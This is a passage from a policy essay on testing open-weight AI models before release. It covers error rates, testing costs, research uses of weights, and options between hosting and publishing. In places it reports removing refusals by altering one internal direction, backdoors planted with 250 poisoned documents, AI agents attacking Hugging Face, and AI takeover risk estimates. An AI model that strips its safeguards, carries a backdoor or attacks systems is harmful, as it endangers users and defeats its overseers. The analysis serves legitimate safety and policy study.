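| Total flagged | 23.75 | 8.31 |
| Share of flags that are false | 80% | 46% |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.25 | 0.49 |

With one test, about 24 models are flagged and 19 of them are safe. This happens because there are 95 safe models and only 5 dangerous ones, so a modest error rate among the safe models outweighs nearly perfect detection among the dangerous ones. In general, if *d* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test detects and *f* the share of safe models it flags, then:

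false share of flags = (1 − *d*)*f* / [(1 − *d*)*f* + *ds*]

A second test of equal accuracy removes four fifths of the false alarms. But it also roughly doubles the expected number of dangerous models missed, because a dangerous model is now cleared if either test fails to detect it.

The improvement depends on the two tests having unrelated errors. Two multiple-choice tests on virology would probably overrate the same models, those that know a lot of facts but give poor practical advice. A laboratory trial would be a better second test because its errors can have different causes.

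Nobody knows the true value of *d*, and it is likely to rise as open-weight models become more capable. If 30 of the 100 models were dangerous, the first test would flag an average of 28.5 of them and 14 safe ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be false. The objection from false alarms is therefore strongest when few models are near the threshold, but cheap tests can then clear most of them.

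### What peak testing costs

A developer would have to spend $1 million on fine-tuning in biology and another $1 million in cybersecurity to match even the lowest seven-figure budget. That would add a third to the estimated $6 million cost of training a model like gpt-oss-120b. Testing the fine-tuned versions costs much less. At the prices in AISI's study, even a hundred full runs on a cyber range with Opus 4.5 would cost less than $10,000.

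People and data may be harder to obtain than computing. Even the fairly harmless material in WMDP cost more than $200,000, and a test like TroubleshootingBench depends on scientists willing to share unpublished procedures. Such tests also have to stay private, because a model can learn the answers from a public copy. Each developer may therefore end up paying for its own.

Trials with human participants are the most expensive. The 153 people in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay would come to roughly $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials or staff. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. No company could run a trial like this for every release and keep to a normal schedule.

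Delaying a release also has drawbacks, though so far developers have mostly delayed for weeks rather than months. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. The model, which Z.AI had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws.

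Many of these costs are the same for every developer, so a strict testing rule could favour large firms. A $1 million testing programme adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but triples the cost of one that took $500,000. University groups and start-ups might stop publishing models, leaving the field to companies that can easily sell hosted access instead. This should worry people who value open weights as a limit on those companies' power.

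However, the adversary's budget should depend on the model. An attacker with $1 million has no reason to spend it improving a model that cost $100,000 to train when much better ones are free to download. The developer of a weak model can stop its fine-tuning once an attacker would do better to start from another model. A small developer faces the full expense only if its model is among the strongest available, and such a developer has probably had access to a lot of money or built on another company's weights.

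### Screening and shared tests

A developer can save most of the expense by running cheap tests first. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, lets a developer treat a model as safe from catastrophic misuse without intensive testing if three conditions are met. The model must score below set levels on general benchmarks. It must score well below both human experts and the leading models of early 2024 on inexpensive tests of biology, hacking and AI research. The developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

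If a model fails any condition, the developer then tests it thoroughly for hazardous capabilities, which can include fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks. METR would have the developer repeat this process every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it tested.

METR leaves the limits blank, but it advises setting them conservatively and gives scores to compare them with. On a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, for instance, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. Conservative limits are right for a first test, because a thorough second test can correct a false alarm, but nobody will look again at a dangerous model that passed. In the example of 100 models, a developer would need to run the expensive second test only on the 24 that the first one flagged, which would cut the number of second tests by about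 three quarters.

METR's example fixes the comparison at early 2024, so the exempt level does not rise as the leading models improve. But as the field advances, fewer of the models people want to use are exempt, so the savings shrink.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also recommends tiered testing, using capability triggers and safety benchmark results to decide which models get the more rigorous and costly evaluations. For open-weight models, the capability trigger should count most, since a safety benchmark can reward refusals that users can later remove.

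Comparing a model with similar ones is another way to save effort. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites cyber evaluations by the company Irregular, which describe Beam as a capable assistant for standard, known kinds of attack, unable to carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish, and broadly in line with comparable open-weight models. Under the developer's policy, a model can receive the lowest risk rating only if it does not materially expand the threat those other models already pose. However, any mistakes in the earlier tests carry over to the comparison. If nobody fine-tuned the older models for harm, showing that Beam matches them is weak evidence about its peak capability.

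Shared tools can spread the fixed costs across developers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses existing test collections to grade models on the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and can display either average or worst-case results. It also checks whether a model wrongly refuses legitimate security questions, which is a different kind of false alarm. A small developer could document its model cheaply with such a tool. But several of the tests measure whether the model complies with harmful requests, so the developer would still need a fine-tuned version to estimate the model's peak capability.

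Governments can pay for some of the testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after Z.AI published the weights. CAISI notes that Z.AI had not reported any cyber benchmark results of its own. If CAISI had received the model three weeks before release, it could have done similar work in time to inform the decision to release it, without much delay. A public body can also keep one set of secret tests and use it on every company's models, so companies don't each have to write their own.

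Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should already use independent evaluators. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), those evaluators should get access to the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations. Companies are exempt if they have shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption means small developers don't have to do the impossible, but failing to find an evaluator is no evidence that a model is safe. Publicly funded testers would reduce the need for that exemption.

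### Comparing the two errors

A developer can accept many false alarms if each one does little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model. In June 2025 one AI safety researcher estimated that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. There would be no such deaths in most years. The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the researcher took to have killed about 30 million people.

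The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The researcher thought these models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about a third of a percent, or additional deaths from worse pandemics and smaller attacks. The estimate also depends on how many people would attempt a biological attack with some competence, which nobody knows. A few widely reported attacks might inspire others, but terrorists have rarely chosen the methods that would kill the most people.

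The researcher compared open release with a world in which no such models are public and hosted models have good safeguards. If attackers can easily get around the safeguards on hosted models, open weights add fewer deaths. Better screening of DNA orders would also reduce the number of added deaths. The estimate applies only to models that help amateurs significantly, and the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 did.

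If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the harm comes to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The only benefits that count against this are those that a hosted version of the same model could not provide. The researcher doubted that these were that large, leaving aside the value of open models for research on other AI risks, but thought that this research value might still justify a release.

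The example of 100 models shows how the comparison affects the choice of tests. The table gives the total loss from both kinds of error, counting one false alarm as 1.

| Cost of releasing one dangerous model | Publish everything | One test | Two tests, withholding only if both flag the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 21.5 | 8.7 |
| 64 | 320 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 269 | 491 |

The second test spares about 15 more safe models but lets through an extra quarter of a dangerous one on average, or one dangerous model for every 64 safe ones. It is therefore worse if a dangerous release costs more than 64 times as much as a false alarm. If a dangerous release costs $100 billion a year, the second test is worthwhile only when withholding a safe model costs the public more than about $1.6 billion a year. That would be a lot for one model, given that most users could still reach it as a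 hosted service. If the true loss from a dangerous release were a hundredth of the estimate, the threshold would fall to about $16 million, and the second test would look much better.

A second test that caught 99% of dangerous models instead of 95%, while still flagging 20% of the safe ones, would let through only one extra dangerous model for every 320 safe ones it cleared. A developer that wants to overrule a worrying biology result should therefore use a better test than the one that produced it, not just another quick benchmark.

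The $100 billion figure covers all such models together, so it fits the first dangerous model to be published better than the tenth.

A false alarm also costs less if the developer corrects it. Suppose keeping a safe model private costs the public $1 billion a year. If the developer retests the model after three months and then publishes it, the loss is about $250 million, but if nobody reviews the decision, the loss continues until the model is obsolete. Developers that withhold weights because of a test result should therefore set a retest date when they make the decision.

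## Objections from open research and defence

Even a perfectly accurate test could lead to a bad decision, because the peak-capability rule is based only on harm. The decision is the same whether the weights would help thousands of researchers or nobody, so someone can agree that a model is dangerous and still object to withholding it.

The objection has to count the right benefits, though. Let *G* be the good a model does and *H* the harm. A developer that weighed both would publish the weights when:

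*G*(public) − *G*(hosted) > *H*(public) − *H*(hosted)

Suppose publishing a model would do 100 units of good and 15 of harm, while hosting it would do 90 of good and 3 of harm. Publishing it instead of hosting it adds 10 units of good but 12 of harm, so hosting is better, even though the good far exceeds the harm either way.

A supporter of the rule could reply that the threshold already accounts for benefits, if *T* marks a level of danger that no plausible benefit would outweigh. This reply is convincing for models far above the threshold but less so for models just above it, because two models with the same peak capability can differ greatly in how useful their weights are.

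### Research that needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied what researchers do with model weights that they could not do through a website or API. They reviewed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed an open model's weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight uses. Five were possible only with the weights: training a model further on general text, compressing it, combining it with another model, modifying it in other ways, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly needed the weights because companies offer only limited versions of either. The eighth was prompting, which was almost the only thing researchers did with closed models.

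Miller and colleagues selected papers that needed the weights, so their study shows the range of such research but not how common it is. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, found a similar divide at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers there contained almost no interventional evidence (evidence from changing something and observing the effect) about closed models.

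Some research using open-weight models is about safety. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy statement from a company that publishes its models, credits open weights with the discovery that refusal training is shallow. Researchers found that they could remove refusals by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that safety training mainly affected the first few words of an answer. The case against trusting safeguards therefore rests partly on research using models that developers chose to publish.

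Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment. Companies retire old versions of hosted models, and Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can then replicate findings based on those versions. A developer could solve much of this problem by keeping retired models available to researchers, but it would still control whether anyone could check an embarrassing result.

Outsiders can examine a model more thoroughly when its weights are published than when it is only hosted, but they may still miss what its developer wanted to hide. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute policy proposal from October 2026, cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a backdoor in a model. It calls checking open weights for such sabotage challenging, if not impossible.

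### Whether research needs the most capable model

The rule would leave weaker open-weight models available, so how much it would hinder research depends on how many studies need the strongest ones. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues came across had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Much of the work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, starts with even smaller models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews methods such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Researchers mainly validate these methods on models of roughly 1 or 2 billion parameters before scaling them up. For models above 10 billion parameters, the main open resources are two collections built for Google's Gemma models.

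Scientists in other fields have also mostly used small models. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) linked 1,629 AI models to about 522,000 papers that cite them. Since 2019, 78% of the models scientists adopted had open weights. In 2024, nearly three quarters of those they adopted had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Many of these were image models, however, and the data end in 2024.

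*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) gives more recent figures for research with large language models. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using open weights reached 44.0% in 2026. Recent growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. The families include models of many sizes, so the figures do not show how many researchers used the largest.

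Many researchers may choose small models because they can't afford the processors for large ones, so the models they have used are an imperfect guide to what they need. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using larger models appeared in higher-impact journals and received more citations, even after allowing for field and year. That could be because larger models produce better science, or because well-funded groups can afford both larger models and better research.

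Small models are good substitutes only if the results carry over to large ones. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that they do. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, then found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that nearly always disabled it. They transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Another group transferred adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the leading models are far larger, and a method could stop working at some size in between.

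The need for a strong model seems to vary with the type of study:

| Study | Model it needs |
|---|---|
| Developing a way to read or adjust a model's internals | Usually a small one |
| Checking that the method works at scale | A large one, though not necessarily the best |
| Studying behaviour that appears only in strong models, such as recognising a test | One of the strongest |
| Repeating a published experiment | The model used in the original, whatever its size |
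| Measuring how dangerous further training can make a model | The model in question |

Developers and outside testers can do the work in the last row before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The real loss is in the third row. If a developer withholds its strongest models, whose behaviour is the most worrying, only people with its permission can study their internals.

### An argument for tolerance

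One AI safety researcher estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year. The researcher still argued that people focused on loss of control, in which extremely capable AI systems take power from humans, should not oppose the release of such models. The researcher put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30% and expected perhaps 20% of people to die from it and other causes.

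Open weights could reduce that later risk in two ways. Safety researchers outside the large companies could freely fine-tune strong models, remove their refusals and study their internals. The public would also see what AI can do, which might lead governments to take the danger more seriously. On this view, the later risk is so large that even a slight reduction outweighs many deaths from misuse.

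A rough calculation shows how small a reduction in deaths from AI takeover and other AI disasters would offset the deaths from open models. If those disasters are expected to kill 20% of the world's 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. One year of open models at this level would offset its 100,000 deaths if it lowered that total by one part in 16,000. If the disasters are expected to kill only 0.1% of people, or 8 million, it would have to lower the total by one part in 80.

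A reduction of one part in 16,000 is easy to imagine, but so is an increase of the same size. The researcher acknowledged that open weights might also help people outside the large companies make AI more capable in general, which would probably be bad. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the small effect is a reduction or an increase, and nobody has measured it.

The researcher did not recommend campaigning for such releases either, and described them as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. The argument for tolerating them was partly political, since a fight with supporters of open models would do serious political damage. The researcher still wanted companies to keep their existing promises, test their models properly, filter virology out of the training data and press for better screening of DNA orders. The researcher would probably stop tolerating the releases once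 models could speed up AI research by about half, or copy and sustain themselves without human help. The case for tolerance would also weaken if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

One reply to this argument was that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, R1 and V3. They had preferred QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. A developer could therefore publish small models, withhold large ones and preserve most of the research benefit until the small ones became dangerous too. The original researcher agreed that the matter was uncertain but expected large open models to become more useful as the software for working with them improved. Another participant pointed out that people did use 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The data on model sizes mostly support the reply,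 but they describe only work that researchers could afford.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay from August 2026, recommends tolerating open-weight models on the grounds that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly to the first small one. It expects that criminals who use open models for hacking would cause limited damage at first, and that governments would step in before the damage became catastrophic. AI takeover might come without such a warning, so the essay recommends saving political effort for that risk. On bioterrorism, it notes that the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists killed a median of zero people. A model that doubled an attacker's effectiveness would probably alarm governments before a later one multiplied it by a thousand.

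The essay admits that biological attacks may be too rare to give a warning in time. A second difficulty is that a ban passed after the first attack cannot recall the model used in it. The ban would prevent the release of stronger models, which might be enough if the first model was only slightly dangerous. The peak-capability rule is meant for cases where a later ban would not be enough.

### Hugging Face's use of an open model

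The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a swarm of AI agents carried out the attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

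Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack with leading hosted AI models, but the analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. No attack data or stolen credentials left the company.

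OpenAI, whose agents turned out to be responsible for the attack, confirmed that Hugging Face had begun using open models to investigate before the two companies made contact. The attack had therefore involved a closed model, and safeguards on other closed models had hindered the defence.

This is a single case, and what it implies for the peak-capability rule depends on how strong a model the defenders needed. Hugging Face did not report trying a weaker one. Reading a log is easier than planning an intrusion, so a model below a sensible cyber threshold might have been good enough. But AISI found that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at the time, and a strict threshold might have kept its weights private.

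Providers could also exempt verified defenders from some safeguards. An exemption would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would have needed approval before the attack and would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and prepare a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

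### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

Eight days after the disclosure, companies including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI published a letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and lists more than 200 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which nearly matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American ones.

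The letter accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find flaws that one company would miss. It also calls a few closed models single points of failure. Its examples come from cybersecurity, and it does not discuss biology or say whether any level of capability would be too dangerous to publish.

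Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that they widen access, give customers control and increase competition in some uses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

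Both sides have commercial interests. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging cheaper competitors. Many signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on open models, so they benefit when weights are free.

The two positions are closer than the publicity suggested. Tech Policy Press published a response that accepts the case against a ban but says that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk. That view is compatible with both the letter's text and Amodei's proposal. The test result that should stop a release remains unsettled. Amodei wants the tests to show whether open models pose more risk, but he does not give a score or say how much credit removable safeguards should get.

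### Whether attackers gain more in biology

Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years. A short formula helps to test this. Suppose publishing a model multiplies the number of attacks that would succeed by *k*, and that defenders who have the weights then stop a share *s* of them. The release reduces the number of successful attacks only if:

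*k*(1 − *s*) < 1, which means *s* > 1 − 1/*k*

If the model raises the number of attacks by 30%, defenders have to stop 23% of the new total to break even. If the number doubles, they have to stop half, and if it grows tenfold, 90%. The share *s* includes only attacks that defenders could not have stopped with a hosted model.

In cybersecurity, defenders might reach such a share, because a model that finds flaws is useful to them too and a software company can send a patch to millions of machines at once. Defenders are also numerous, and many have private data, so they benefit from running a model themselves. But organisations are often slow to install patches, and Thinking Machines warns that a capable model could speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems. No study has measured *k* and *s* for a real release, so the letter's confident view of defence is as untested as the opposite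 view.

Biology looks worse for defenders than cybersecurity. A model may suggest a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. The laboratories that do this work are also fewer and easier to identify than the owners of computer networks, so vetted access to a hosted model could meet more of their needs, which makes *s* small.

This does not show that *k* is large. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices on its main tasks, and terrorists face the same physical difficulty that slows vaccine makers. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible but conditional: if a model does help attackers carry out biological attacks, giving defenders the weights is unlikely to cancel out the effect.

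This supports separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. A developer has little reason to raise *T* because of defensive benefits in biology, but has some reason to in cybersecurity, especially if defenders get the model first. A model that fails only the cyber test may be a good candidate for a delayed release. If the results were averaged into one score, good prospects for repairing software might offset a dangerous result in virology.

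### Privacy, local control and concentration of power

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data there, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without warning. These benefits require open weights, but most do not require the most capable models. The industry letter itself recommends keeping the strongest models for the hardest problems and using "efficient, specialized models everywhere else". The rule would permit many of those smaller models. A hospital would lose the difference in capability between the best model the rule allows and the one it blocks. That difference may be slight for discharge letters and larger for difficult diagnoses.

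The loss is harder to avoid when the concern is concentrated power, because a small open model does little to limit a company whose private model is far better. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, knowledge of how to train and deploy AI may end up in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. Astral Codex Ten compares the possible futures to those of free farmers and serfs.

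This disadvantage will probably grow. *T* stays fixed in the peak-capability rule while closed models keep improving, so the gap between them and the best permitted open model will widen unless developers can improve a model's general ability without improving its dangerous ones. However, there is little direct evidence about the benefit of open models. They do bring down prices, because any company with servers can offer them, and the Manhattan Institute describes competition pushing those prices towards the cost of computing. It is much less clear whether they also prevent abuses of political power. Amodei mainly fears an authoritarian state having a stronger model than anyone else, and he considers it irrelevant whether that state publishes the weights.

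### If a rival publishes an equal model

Some developers argue that withholding a model achieves little when others will publish something just as good. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

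Thinking Machines used a similar argument for its model Inkling. Four outside organisations tested the model, and the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, since people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous areas. The fine-tuning it describes removed refusals, so the result is closer to a helpful-only score than to a measure of peak capability. The company also assessed marginal risk, so Inkling could have passed while exceeding a fixed threshold.

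If a rival's equally capable model is already public, withholding another prevents little harm, but most of the reason for publishing it is gone too. Researchers can study the rival's model, defenders can run it, and hospitals can use it without sending their data elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, did not need an American company to publish anything.

The remaining argument is a preference about who supplies the model. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. It also fears hidden backdoors, though it acknowledges no public evidence of a state-planted one. These are reasonable grounds for wanting trustworthy alternatives, but they make a stronger case for a safe American model, which the peak-capability rule would allow, than for a dangerous one.

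The argument also fails for a developer that is ahead. If its rivals are six months behind, publishing the weights gives attackers the capability six months sooner and may help the rivals catch up.

### Between hosting and publishing

Developers have several ways to keep some of the benefits of open weights without publishing a model that fails the test.

| Approach | Benefits it keeps | Benefits it loses |
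|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to the full model | Study of the strongest models; defence by approved groups | Open replication; most local control and competition |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adaptation to a user's own needs | Privacy, permanence and full access to internals |
| Delayed release | All of them, eventually | Early research and defence |
| A smaller model | Privacy, and much interpretability research | Study of behaviour that appears only in large models; strong competition |
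| A model without hazardous knowledge | Nearly all, if general ability survives | Legitimate research that needs that knowledge |

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations suggests that in future only verified users might get the weights of some advanced models. The risk of theft would grow with the number of copies. If 200 laboratories each held a copy, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 87%. With 20 laboratories it would be 18%. Letting researchers use the model on the developer's machines is safer, but the developer can then see what they are doing and decide who may continue. An independent body could choose the researchers so that the developer could not exclude its critics.

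Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from a small group of users to monitored public access, then hosted fine-tuning and possibly release of the weights. It claims that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness. The company sells such a service, and the claim holds better for a business adapting a model than for a researcher examining one. Hosted fine-tuning also lets attackers do more than ordinary access does. The company says each stage should begin only when the evidence supports it, but has not yet settled what evidence would be enough.

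Delay lowers the risk only if something improves in the meantime. In cybersecurity, Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 gave some organisations time to repair flaws. A delay of a few weeks or months would do little against a pandemic virus if the defences take years to build.

Upadhyay and colleagues would require companies to publish a small "analog" of each leading model within one to three months of its release. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, use the same training data and learn from the original's outputs. An analog of a trillion-parameter model would have 5 to 50 billion parameters, about the size of the models researchers already use. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759. An analog that learns from a dangerous model may acquire some of its abilities, so the developer should also estimate the analog's peak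 capability before publishing it.

Filtering training data keeps the most benefits, because users still get a full-sized model to run and modify. It is most promising for biology, though the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed its limits there, and much less promising for cybersecurity.

American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. An October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute would require them, in return, to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. Start-ups and universities could plan around the releases, and competition and local control would benefit. Researchers would still lack the weights of the best closed models.

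The proposal is compatible with the peak-capability rule if the evaluators fine-tune each model for harm and can refuse to pass it. A fixed schedule could pressure them to approve a borderline model, so the law would need to let a company miss a date without losing its protection. Manhattan Institute also wants the models to be better than the Chinese alternatives but still safe to publish, and admits that the range is narrow. If the best Chinese open model exceeded the threshold, an American one could beat it and still pass only if it were better at ordinary work and weaker in the dangerous areas. Filtering might make that possible in biology, but in cybersecurity the range could disappear because the useful and dangerous skills are very similar.
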